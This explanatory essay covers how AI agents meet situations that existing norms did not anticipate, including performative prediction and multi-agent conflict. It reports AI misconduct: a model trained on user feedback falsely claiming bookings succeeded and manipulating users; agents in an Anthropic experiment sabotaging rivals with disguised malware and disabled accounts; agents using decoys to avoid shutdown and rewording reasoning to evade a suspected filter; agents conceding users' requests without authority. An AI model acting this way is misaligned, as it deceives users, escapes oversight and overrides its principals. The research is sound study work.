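# Novel situations that deploying AI creates and existing norms never anticipated

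## When existing norms do not fit a new situation

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or buying things. Agents now do work that people used to do, and that work comes with norms: laws, customs, company rules and the written guidance that developers give their models. Most of the people who made those norms expected humans to follow them. Once many agents are at work, some run into situations that exist only because AI is in use, where the norms can give poor guidance or none.

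Suppose Ana would sell her used bicycle for 150 euros and Ben would pay 200 for it. Each has an AI shopping agent that can message other people's agents, and each gives it the advice any market trader would give: get a good price, and let the other side name a figure first. Because each agent waits for the other to name a price, they exchange 900 polite messages about the bicycle overnight without agreeing on a sale, and both owners are billed for the computing.

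Ana is her agent's principal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses that word for the person, group or other body on whose behalf an agent acts. To Ana's agent, Ben's is a non-principal agent, meaning another agent in the same interaction whose instructions Ana's agent has no duty to follow. The advice about who speaks first is a norm, in this case a bargaining custom that both owners turned into an instruction. The deadlock is a second-order situation, meaning one that comes from deploying AI systems and not from the task anyone gave them. Two people might have got stuck in the same way, but one of them would have got bored after a minute or two and ended the deadlock.

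### Three ways a norm can fail

Existing norms can fail in a new situation because none covers it, because a norm's wording does not settle the case, or because a norm clearly applies but following it defeats its purpose.

In September 2025, police on a drink-driving operation in San Bruno, California, saw a driverless Waymo taxi make an illegal U-turn in front of them. They stopped it but wrote no ticket because, as Newsday (2025) reported, their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'". The turn was clearly banned, but the officers had no rule about whom to cite when nobody is driving. A San Bruno sergeant had told NBC News that state law let officers cite only human drivers for moving violations, according to Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn*. That restriction is sensible for human traffic, since it penalizes whoever committed the violation rather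 than an absent owner. Assembly Bill 1777 now lets California police issue traffic citations to the manufacturers of autonomous vehicles, as Asperin (2026) reported in June 2026 in *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*. But knowing whom to cite does not settle what penalty would work, and DeGeurin's *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (2026) reported that police and states were still working out how to punish the companies in September 2026.

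In competition law, it is unclear what counts as communication between AI agents. Lawyers and economists commonly distinguish explicit collusion, in which firms communicate, from tacit collusion, in which they do not. Hammond and colleagues suspect that this distinction may break down for AI agents, which can communicate in ways very different from human speech and writing. For example, it is debatable whether two pricing programs have communicated if each responds to the other's posted prices until both prices are high. Two agents' decisions can also align through a common cause, without any explicit messages between them. Some forms of AI collusion may currently be lawful simply because existing statutes do not cover them.

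Norms that defeat their own purpose are harder to spot, because nobody is breaking a rule. Restaurants commonly let people book a table and cancel it free of charge. The custom survives because phoning many restaurants is a nuisance, so people make few bookings. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. Each booking is allowed, but if a few hundred residents have such assistants, the restaurants fill up with bookings for diners who will never come. Norms can also fail because people are too slow. Putting a person in charge of a trading program is a safeguard only while the person can keep up, and competition pushes firms towards programs that trade much faster than their overseers can react.

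Other norms depend on fear. A driver who fears losing a licence slows down. The software in a driverless car has no such fear, so a fine changes how it drives only if the company that pays the fine then changes the software. Ana and Ben's instruction also depends on a human reaction, since waiting is a good tactic against someone who will eventually tire of it.

### Open texture and the policy vacuum

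Legal philosophers worked on this problem long before there were AI agents. In the best-known treatment, H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule obviously covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates, a toy car or an aeroplane. Hart argued that general words must have "a core of settled meaning", or nobody could use them to communicate, but that around the core lies "a penumbra of debatable cases". Deduction cannot decide those cases, because someone must first classify the thing in question as a vehicle or not. New cases keep arising because "Human invention and natural processes continually throw up such variants on the familiar".

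In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, Hart called this indeterminacy at the edges of a rule "open texture" and gave two reasons why more detailed drafting cannot remove it. The first is "relative ignorance of fact", meaning that legislators cannot know every combination of circumstances the future will bring. The second, more fundamental reason is "relative indeterminacy of aim". The legislators who banned vehicles from the park decided that quiet mattered more than the convenience of cars and buses. They never weighed quiet against the pleasure of children with electric toy cars, because no such toy had occurred to them. A judge therefore cannot settle the toy car case by working out what the legislators had decided. Someone has to make a new choice, which makes the aim of the rule more definite.

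Legal systems handle unforeseen situations by leaving some choices for later, and Hart described two ways of doing this. A legislature can require "safe systems" of work and have a specialist body fill in the details for each industry, or the law can require reasonable care and let courts decide afterwards what care was reasonable. Both take time, which is probably their weak point with AI agents, since many copies of one agent can repeat a questionable act before any court has considered it.

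Hart's American contemporary Lon Fuller thought that even the core of a rule's meaning was less secure than Hart supposed. His example, which Schauer (2008) revisits in *Vehicles in the Park*, is a working military truck that serves as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary talk, but Fuller denied that anyone could tell whether the ban covers it without asking what the ban is for. The disagreement is about whether language alone can settle an easy case, and this matters to whoever has to apply the rule. They can see that a toy car at the park gate is a puzzle, so they can stop and ask. With the truck, nothing in the wording prompts them to ask, because the word "vehicle" fits. An agent that always noticed vague words would still miss cases like this, and could book every table in town because its instructions literally allowed it.

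In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), the American philosopher James Moor argued that computers give people "new choices for action" for which they often have no policy, or only policies that seem inadequate. He called this a "policy vacuum". Because the term includes inadequate policies, the restaurant custom would count too. Moor added that a "conceptual vacuum" often comes with it. Before anyone can decide how to protect a computer program, they have to decide whether it is an expression of an idea, which copyright would traditionally protect, a process, which would fall under patents, or an idea that nobody owns. The San Bruno officers faced a similar problem. Choosing a penalty for the U-turn requires deciding who was driving, which could conceivably be the software, the company or the passenger who ordered the ride.

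One of Moor's examples is a second-order situation that predates AI agents by decades. In the 1984 presidential election, American television networks used computers to project the winner while people were still voting in more than half the states. Computers introduced to count votes and forecast results were now likely to influence how many people voted and for whom, so a question about efficient counting became one about what a fair election is. This is close to what is now called self-induced shift, in which a system's deployment changes the situations it has to handle.

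Ordinary bugs fall outside the subject because, if an agent misreads a price and overpays, everyone knows what it should have done. Deliberate misuse by people also falls outside it, since existing norms against fraud, theft and similar acts usually cover it. Moor gives the example of someone who breaks into an office and steals computers, which is ordinary burglary.

### A shift in the facts and in the norms

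Engineers know a statistical version of this difficulty as distribution shift, a difference between the situations a machine learning system trained on and those it meets in use. The system learns its behaviour from examples, and its developers usually test it on more examples of the same sort. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls the premise that no such shift will occur the "closed-world assumption".

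If x is a situation as the system observes it and y is the correct response, then p(x) describes how often each situation occurs, and p(y|x) describes which response is correct given the situation. In a covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. This happens when a vision model that learned from daytime pictures is used at night, because the images are darker but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same. In a concept shift, p(x) stays the same and p(y|x) changes, so a familiar input now calls for a different answer.

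Meeting different agents can change both the behaviour an AI system encounters and the right way to respond to it. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot that moves from dealing with a hospital's staff to dealing with its patients in the same building. *MetaMind* (2026) isolates the effect of a new partner. It trained populations of agents on battle maps from SMAC, a benchmark based on the video game StarCraft. It then took a team whose members were used to working together and replaced one of them at random with an agent from the wider population. The game worked as before, but the newcomer behaved differently and relied on different unspoken conventions, which can be enough to make a team stop working together effectively.

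Hammond and colleagues regard the actions and adaptations of other agents as a key source of distribution shift. In particular, they warn that an agent trained with partners who all bargained in similar ways may be catastrophically overconfident when it meets a different kind of opponent in a high-stakes negotiation.

Ana's agent is in that position. If it learned to haggle from records of people haggling, then in nearly every example somebody eventually gave in, but Ben's agent never does. The facts have changed, and so has the right action. After a person's tenth polite message, waiting may still work, but after the tenth from a machine with mirror-image instructions, one side should name a figure. Whether this is strictly a concept shift depends on what x includes. If the messages read exactly like a person's, the same observation now calls for a different response. If they reveal that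 a machine is writing, one could describe the case as a region of x that the training examples never reached.

The more serious difficulty lies with y. For the camera at night, engineers can take pictures in the dark and label the pedestrians. Nobody can label the bicycle case, because nobody has decided how the two agents should treat each other. It is unsettled, for example, whether Ana's agent may depart from her instruction, or whether it should reveal her lowest price if Ben's agent reveals his highest. This is Hart's indeterminacy of aim in another form. Someone would still have to choose the proper conduct even if more data showed how such encounters usually go.

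### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Testing each agent alone will not reveal these cases. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that agents which appear safe in separate tests may produce an unsafe result when their decisions interact. Hammond and colleagues classify the ways agents can fail together by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and how closely their objectives align.

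Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same objective. Teammates who can only win or lose together share an objective in this sense, but two runners who both want the gold medal do not. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on the driving rules of America, where drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on those of India, where they pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated encounters, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The models were old (GPT-3.5) and the experimenters had built in the mismatch, so the failure rate is a poor guide to how often real vehicles would clash. But the experiment shows that conventions that each work on their own can be dangerous together. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better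 at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They do not expect the same of conflict or collusion, which greater capability may make worse.

Conflict, used more broadly here than in everyday speech, covers any case in which agents with different but partly compatible objectives reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Economists would say that such an outcome is not on the Pareto frontier. Wars, lawsuits and overfishing all qualify. The unsold bicycle does too, even though neither agent did anything hostile, because any price between 150 and 200 euros would have left both Ana and Ben better off.

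Collusion usually means secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, as when firms agree to keep prices high. Hammond and colleagues broaden the term to cover cooperation between AI systems where people do not want it, even if nobody intended it. It may be hard to ascribe any intent to a simple trading program, and its developers may not have intended collusion either, since a program that learns from profits can learn that colluding is profitable. Under the broader definition, agents whose interests do not compete at all can also collude, if nobody wanted what they do together. This matters beyond markets because many proposals for making AI safe have one system check another's work, which is not a safeguard if the two cooperate.

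## How deployed systems change the situations they face

Like the television forecasts of the 1984 election, many machine learning systems can influence what they predict. Developers train a system on past data and release it, and then people, companies and other programs respond to it. The shift between the training data and the conditions the system now operates in is self-induced, because the system itself partly caused it.

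Suppose the developers of the restaurant-booking assistant trained it on records from years when diners phoned and most of them turned up. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine what the surplus bookings of such assistants might lead to in San Francisco in 2027. The restaurants' own software responds by overbooking, and pricing programs raise prices because they treat the surplus bookings as demand. On a Friday evening, fully booked restaurants have empty tables while hundreds of people cannot get dinner. If the developers retrain the assistant on the latest records, it learns from a market it helped create. It may well learn to book even more tables, since any single booking has become less reliable.

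People's responses to a prediction can reinforce it or defeat it. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) contrasts online recommendations, which can fulfil themselves because users click on whatever ranks highly, with traffic predictions, which can negate themselves because drivers jam the recommended route. Other changes happen regardless of the system, as when a crash-prediction program trained on summer data is used in snow. In practice the two kinds of change usually occur together, as Lee and Zrnic (2026) point out in *Partially Performative Prediction*, so it is hard to tell how much of a change the system caused.

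### Learning to exploit the shift

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) introduced the usual technical term for self-induced shift, "auto-induced distributional shift", in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They defined it as an algorithm changing the distribution of its own inputs, and asked when a learning system would exploit it. For example, a news site might score its recommender on how accurately it predicts users' clicks. The developers want only better predictions, but the recommender can also raise its score by making the audience easier to predict, such as by driving away readers with varied tastes.

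Some self-induced shift is welcome. For example, a good collision warning makes its own prediction false because the driver brakes. The worry is about systems that gain from a shift nobody wanted. Krueger and colleagues built two very simple "unit tests" to detect this behavior. In each test, a system can do well either in the intended way or by changing its future inputs.

In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers centred on zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other number stops varying at the next step, so a worse guess now makes the later problem easier. In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating loses it half a point immediately and earns it a full point one step later. The experimenters set the learning algorithm to count only the immediate reward, so the agent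 should never cooperate. This is the desired behaviour because an agent that really ignores the future has no incentive to reshape its future inputs.

Ordinary learning methods almost always passed. The experimenters then added population-based training, in which many learners train side by side and copies of the best-scoring fifth periodically replace the worst-scoring fifth. The score stayed the same, but large populations now often failed both tests, probably in part because learners that happened to make their own future easier scored well and were copied. In the prisoner's dilemma, another outer training loop that rewarded results over several steps also led to failures. So did Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, the Q-learning agent cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time. Because the agent usually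 repeated its last move, the algorithm attributed the reward for its previous cooperation to its current cooperation.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so a learner that improves its future surroundings leaves the benefit to the next learner. This reduced failures in both tests nearly to the level of the ordinary methods. It did not work well in a larger simulation of a news site, where population-based training raised accuracy faster but also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. Krueger and colleagues had built the shift into all these environments, so the experiments cannot show how common the problem is, only that changing the training method can make it appear even if the goal stays the same.

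Language models have since shown a related problem. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn approval from simulated users. When a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another scenario, users were deciding whether to do something harmful, and those who did it gave better ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead. This scenario is closest to self-induced shift because the model changed the people who were about to rate it.

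The behaviour could also be hard to notice. When only 2% of the simulated users in a therapy scenario were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else. Mixing safety data into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on safety tests. Having another model filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The users were simulated, and unrealistic in places by the experimenters' own account, so the results show what this kind of training can teach a model, but not how often this has happened in commercial products.

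The evidence that real inputs shift is stronger than the evidence that AI systems cause the shift. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used prompts that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They trained small models on prompts from one period, user group or region and tested them on another. On average, these models lost 73% of head-to-head comparisons with models trained on data from the test setting. The losses were particularly heavy between user groups and regions. But new users with new needs could produce such differences even if the chatbots had not changed anyone's behaviour.

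### The mathematics of performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave the feedback loop its standard mathematical form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In one of their examples, a bank predicts a high risk of default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers that make up a model. In ordinary machine learning the data come from a fixed distribution D. Here they come from D(θ), the distribution that results when people act on model θ. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a data point z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that it brings about:

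PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data points z from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, counting the change that each model would cause. A model is performatively stable if it does best on the data that its own deployment produces, with those data held fixed, so retraining it on them gives the same model.

Suppose a video platform predicts how many minutes people will watch a video and gives more prominence to videos with high predictions. People then watch an average of 10 + eθ minutes, where θ is the prediction and e is how strongly the prediction affects viewing. Each retraining sets the new prediction to this average, so θ(next) = 10 + eθ.

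| Retraining round | e = 0.5 | e = 1.2 | e = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 | 0 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 | 10 |
| Long run | settles at 20 | grows without limit | alternates forever |

A stable prediction must satisfy θ = 10 + eθ, so it equals 10/(1 − e). Each retraining multiplies the distance from that value by e. With e = 0.5 the distance halves each time, from 20 to 10 to 5 to 2.5. With e = 1.2 the stable prediction would be −50, which makes no sense as a number of minutes, and every retraining moves the model further from it. A negative e describes self-negating predictions, such as a traffic forecast that keeps drivers away from the road it predicts will be busy.

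More generally, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, as Perdomo and colleagues proved. Otherwise, it may never settle. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes by a given amount, β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change, and γ is a minimum for how strongly the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. For squared error, the usual loss for predicting an average, β and γ are equal. If the prediction shifts all outcomes by the same amount, ε is the absolute value of e, so the condition holds when e is between −1 and 1.

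In the video example the stable prediction is also the optimal one, because the prediction changes the average outcome and not the spread. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the two can differ. For example, the coin might land heads 70% of the time if the forecast is 50%, with every extra percentage point in the forecast adding 0.2 points to the real chance. The stable forecast is then 75%, which is exactly right once people have heard it. The optimal forecast is 83%, although the real chance is then only about 77%. Exaggerating improves the score because it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, which more than makes up for the forecast being wrong. So a developer who minimises performative risk may get the behaviour that Krueger and colleagues were testing for, in which a system improves its score by changing the outcomes it is predicting.

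A stable model is not necessarily a good one either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

Hardt shows that developers can stop a runaway loop by adding a penalty for large predictions. With e = 1.2 and a penalty of 0.5 times the squared prediction, each retraining gives θ(next) = (10 + 1.2θ)/1.5. The predictions run 0, 6.7, 12, 16.3 and settle at about 33.3 minutes. But people then watch for 50 minutes, so the prediction is stable but badly wrong. This may be acceptable on a platform that only needs to rank its videos, since under Hardt's assumptions the penalty shrinks all predictions proportionally and keeps their order. Hardt finds a similar steadying effect when language models train partly on text from their predecessors. If a tenth of each round's data is fresh and reliable, the gap between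 the model and the reliable source shrinks by a tenth per round in the idealised case of unlimited data.

An operator has to know e to use any of this. In the simple example, two retrainings are enough to calculate it, because the prediction rose by 10 and then by 5, so e is 5/10. This works only if nothing else changed in the meantime. The people the operator observes may also respond differently from the wider population. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes a worst case in which the sample, such as an app's existing users, behaves just as the model predicted while the wider population does the opposite.

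### Who adapts, and whether they do so strategically

The function D(θ) describes how the data change, but not who changes them or why. Trivedi and colleagues distinguish three channels:

- **People adapt.** Students may reorganise their studying around an AI tutor, so the tutor meets a different kind of learner.
- **Institutions adapt.** Employers who screen applications by algorithm may revise their hiring criteria and procedures, and financial regulators have repeatedly changed their rules in response to algorithmic trading.
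- **Other algorithms adapt.** Search engines change how they rank pages, and the tools that website owners use to climb the rankings change in reply. Pricing programs also learn from one another's prices.

Developers can update a model in days, but new laws and customs take months or years. For part of that time, people have to apply norms that suited the earlier situation.

Trivedi and colleagues hold that the details of these adaptations are uncertain but that they "will be strategic". They argue that a system which exploits a regularity in other people's behaviour gives those people a reason to change it. If booking assistants take advantage of free cancellation, restaurants have a reason to charge for it, and that reason grows stronger as the assistants hold more tables. Trivedi and colleagues call this property self-undermining and say it must occur when others choose their best response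 to the system, the regularity depends on their behaving as before, and their response hurts the system. If the response is strong enough, the harm exceeds the direct gain, and a system that does better on historical data does worse in use.

People sometimes change their behavior in response to a deployed system. Students look for ways around software that detects AI-written text, and universities rewrite their rules in turn. Tax advisers adapt to the algorithms that select returns for audit. In Perdomo and colleagues' loan example, applicants alter the details the bank's model relies on when a better decision is worth more to them than the cost of the change. If soldiers learn that a military robot holds fire when it detects raised hands, some may raise their hands to trick it.

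The claim is weaker for the human cases that Trivedi and colleagues document, most of which involve the loss of a skill. Habitual users of satellite navigation form weaker mental maps, and writers pay less attention to spelling when a spell-checker is available. These users aren't trying to gain an advantage over the system, and the change doesn't necessarily hurt it. People who cannot find their own way need satellite navigation more, and writers who accept a program's suggested phrases produce text that is easier for the program to predict. These responses are closer to self-fulfilling predictions than to self-undermining ones. Even without strategic behavior, lost skills can do harm where a person is supposed to catch the machine's mistakes, as with a pilot who has grown rusty from relying on autopilot.

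Algorithms can also respond without strategy. If many household devices switch on when electricity is cheap and off when it is expensive, together they can make demand on the grid swing up and down, even if each follows a fixed rule that takes no account of the others.

A response is likely to be strategic when the people affected can observe how the system behaves, would gain by changing their own behaviour and are able to do so. A gradual loss of skill may be predictable from past data, but someone trying to beat a system will look for cases that its designers overlooked. Performative prediction, the standard mathematical approach, is better suited to gradual change. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes that it relies on people's responses being smooth and does not focus on what they want. Responses to a cut-off are often abrupt.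 Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 1 when the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. Repeated retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists.

### Autocurricula

When several learning systems adapt to one another, one system's response can create a new problem for the others. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) calls this sequence of challenges an autocurriculum, because the learners generate it themselves. The paper starts with the example of a single player who places black stones on a board to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to put stones all along the edge, and once the player has found it, there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player who places white stones turns the game into Go, which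 has occupied people for millennia.

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes such a sequence in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. The hiders earned a point whenever all of them were out of sight and lost one whenever a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers' scores were the reverse. The agents got no reward for touching the boxes and ramps in the play area. At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters by locking boxes in place. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls, and within 10 million more the hiders had learned to lock the ramps away at the edge of the play area.

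The researchers expected no new strategies after this. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. The simulation let agents move themselves even when they weren't standing on the ground, so a seeker that held on to the box beneath it could move both. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building. The designers did not foresee what the agents would do, even though they had written all the simulation's rules.

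Autocurricula do not always lead to anything new. In games like rock-paper-scissors, players can keep cycling through the same strategies. Challenges can also come from within a group. Leibo and colleagues describe people who share a fishery and begin to punish overfishing. This may save the fish, but someone then has to do the punishing, and everyone would prefer to leave it to somebody else. A further rule might solve that problem and create another. For AI agents, this suggests that a new norm can create situations it does not cover.

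### Events outside the equations

Performative prediction deals mainly with changes in how often things happen. Hardt explicitly assumes that deployment may change the frequency of each kind of input but adds no new kinds. Perdomo and colleagues allow more, and in the example with e = 1.2 the predictions soon exceed any watch time on record. But 36.4 minutes is still a watch time, and squared error measures a mistake about it in the same way as a mistake about 10 minutes. Their framework also assumes that releasing the same model twice produces the same data. This may not hold for restaurants that have learned to overbook, which might continue even if the developers bring back last year's assistant.

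Past data are little help in predicting a kind of event that has never occurred. Trivedi and colleagues argue that nobody can observe in advance how a system will perform at scale among people and programs that know about it. A small trial provides only limited evidence, because fifty test users would not lead any restaurant to start overbooking.

As with Ana and Ben's bicycle, more data would not settle which conduct is right. The loss function usually still scores the new event, but nobody chose that score with the event in mind. The booking assistant's developers may have counted every confirmed table as a success, which made sense when each user wanted one table. In hide-and-seek, people might well disagree about whether riding a box is clever play or cheating. The seekers earned the same reward for it as for any other way of finding the hiders, so they learned to do it.

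## Agents that meet with conflicting instructions

Unlike the hiders and seekers, which were designed to compete, agents in ordinary use can become opponents by accident when two people who have never spoken to each other ask for things that cannot both happen. This can occur even when both requests are sensible and neither agent knows the other exists.

### Three rewrites of one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents received conflicting instructions. In each run, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, started three copies of the same model, each on its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). A fourth machine ran an application's backend, the part that runs on a server, written in Python. The researchers told one copy to move this backend to Rust, another to move it to Go and the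 third to move it to TypeScript. They didn't tell the copies about one another. They watched each run for four hours and did 120 runs with each model.

Only one of the three versions could replace the old backend, so each agent's progress undid the others' work. Every model that Anthropic tested quickly treated this as deliberate obstruction and began to fight back, whereas a person whose finished work kept vanishing would probably ask colleagues about it before suspecting an enemy. The agents shut down one another's programs, wrote scripts to keep doing so, disabled one another's accounts, and disguised their own software as something harmless or as a rival's. Anthropic describes the sabotage as increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware.

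The agents were right that someone was undoing their work, but whoever did so was only carrying out an instruction as ordinary as their own. Each countermeasure then gave the other two agents better evidence of an enemy, so acting on the mistaken belief helped make it true.

Existing norms cover much of this behaviour. People are not supposed to lock colleagues out of a shared server or disguise programs to fool them. At least one agent, a copy of the model Mythos Preview, took this into account. It called cutting off the others' access "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", and then weighed that against an endless fight that would make the program unusable. The norms did not cover the conflict between the agents' orders. Each agent had been told to finish its migration, but not what to do if somebody else had ordered a different one.

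### Force, passivity and truce

Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. In a settlement by force, one agent locked the others out. In a settlement by passivity, all but one of the agents refused to continue. In a truce, all three agreed on a resolution, such as standing down. The remaining runs never settled.

With Mythos 5, the newest model named here, 98% of runs (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle, with dozens of disputes still unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

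Many of the successful agents left messages for one another in text files or in the notes that programmers attach to changes in code. They apologised, removed their malicious programs, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had behaved with integrity and that it had not.

The 98% describes only how the disputes ended. In some runs, Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 agents first ended the conflict by force, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that models better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can resort to force sooner. It suspects that success depends partly on considering the other agents' aims, which Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do. The comparison cannot separate the effect of greater ability from that of any training in cooperation.

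Anthropic tested only its own models, three copies at a time, so the results don't show how Mythos 5 would fare against a different model. Copies of one model probably share ideas about what a fair settlement looks like, so a proposal that one finds reasonable is likely to appeal to the other two. A rival from another developer might take the same apology as a sign of weakness and carry on. Anthropic acknowledges that deployed agents will presumably not all be Claudes.

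### An accident in ordinary use

The contradiction was staged, but Anthropic writes that the test was inspired by "a behavior we've observed in real-world deployment", without identifying the case. A plausible candidate is a "multiagent turf war" in the company's monitored internal traffic, reported two months earlier in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Several Mythos 5 agents were working on mathematics problems, and a fault in the set-up sometimes started them in the same folder, with shared files and a shared limit on how often they could call an outside service. Many of them shut down the agents they were sharing with and used decoys and disguised names to try to avoid being shut down themselves.

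These agents had no contradictory orders, and all of them could have solved their problems by taking turns. Some did not realise that other agents were stopping them. They supposed that a safety filter was scanning their reasoning for forbidden words, so they changed their vocabulary. An overseer who read that reasoning without knowing about the shared folder might well conclude that the agents were trying to evade oversight, when the cause was that somebody had started them in the same folder by mistake.

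*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) suggests that as training makes agents more eager to finish what they start, conflicts may come from subtler mistakes, even where everyone is supposed to be cooperating. The mathematics incident fits this description, though it is a single case.

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the migration experiment, points out that the researchers created the conditions for the fight by giving the agents incompatible tasks and administrator rights that let them disable one another's accounts. In normal use the two seldom occur together. The commentary treats the experiment as a stress test, which can show how a conflict escalates and ends but not how often one starts. That seems right. Narrower access would have ruled out some of the worst acts, but it might not have prevented the fight,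 since the mathematics agents needed only a shared workspace to start shutting one another down.

### A tournament that no user approved

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents proposed a more inventive solution, a tournament that would measure how well the application performed in each language and keep the fastest or most efficient version. In the run that Anthropic describes most fully, the Rust agent expected Rust to win. In its reasoning, it called the idea self-serving but principled, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping", meaning choosing measurements that would favour its own side. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded politely and handed over the code.

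This is a far better way to end a fight than malware. But two users had asked for Go and TypeScript, and their agents gave up those requests under a procedure neither user had seen. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* calls the truce a success but the delegation a failure.

It is hard to find a norm that permits the concession. Under the duty to keep agreements, an agent that accepts a contest and ignores the result has acted in bad faith, but the agreement binds its principal only if the agent had the authority to make it. A lawyer who negotiates a good settlement still needs the client's consent before accepting it. Similarly, Ana's agent could not sell her bicycle for 140 euros because it had lost a fair contest to Ben's agent.

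Another candidate is the general duty to avoid damage, which supports part of what the losers did. Almost any employer would want a worker to stop sabotaging a colleague's server, and the agents needed no special permission to stop. However, an agent can stop work without declaring that its user's request has lost. Two builders who discover that a couple has ordered a door and a window for the same piece of wall would put down their tools and phone the couple. They would not hold a contest to see whose work is better, because the couple may care about something the contest leaves out. The user who asked for Go may have chosen it because the whole team knows it, and no speed test would reveal that.

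The tournament still has some merit. At least two of the three users were going to be disappointed whatever happened. If nobody answers messages at three in the morning, one tested version that works is better than three that keep overwriting each other. The tournament would be easy to defend as a temporary measure, with the winner running until morning, the losers keeping their code and all three users getting an account of what happened. Drawing lots would also have been more neutral than a test whose measurements the likely winner helped to choose.

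Existing norms seem to allow an agent to pause and report the conflict, perhaps with a stopgap. They do not allow it to give up its principal's claim permanently, unless the principal or the developer's guidance on non-principal agents has granted that power. It may also be unclear whom the agent should ask. If all three users work for one company, the decision may belong to whoever is responsible for the backend, who may not be one of the three.

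### The encounter as a game of chicken

In game theory, the dispute is a version of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In a simplified case with only the Rust and Go agents, each can either continue or stand down. If both continue, they wreck each other's work and each gets 0. If only one continues, it gets 3 and the other gets 1, since the other's user at least has a working program. If both stand down and leave the choice to people, each gets 2. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters to the basic problem.

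| | Go agent continues | Go agent stands down |
|---|---|---|
| **Rust agent continues** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Rust agent stands down** | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

The Rust agent's payoff comes first in each pair. If it expects the Go agent to continue, it should stand down, because 1 is better than 0. If it expects the Go agent to stand down, it should continue, because 3 is better than 2. So there are two equilibria, or outcomes in which neither agent can do better by changing only its own choice. In each, one agent continues and the other stands down. Both agents standing down is not an equilibrium, since either could gain by resuming work. This is one reason a truce usually needs something to sustain it, such as a promise or a person who is about to decide.

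The two stable outcomes favour different agents, and nothing in the game selects one of them. There is a third equilibrium in which both choose at random. Let p be the probability that the Go agent continues. The Rust agent's average payoffs are then:

Continue: 0 × p + 3 × (1 − p) = 3 − 3p

Stand down: 1 × p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 − p

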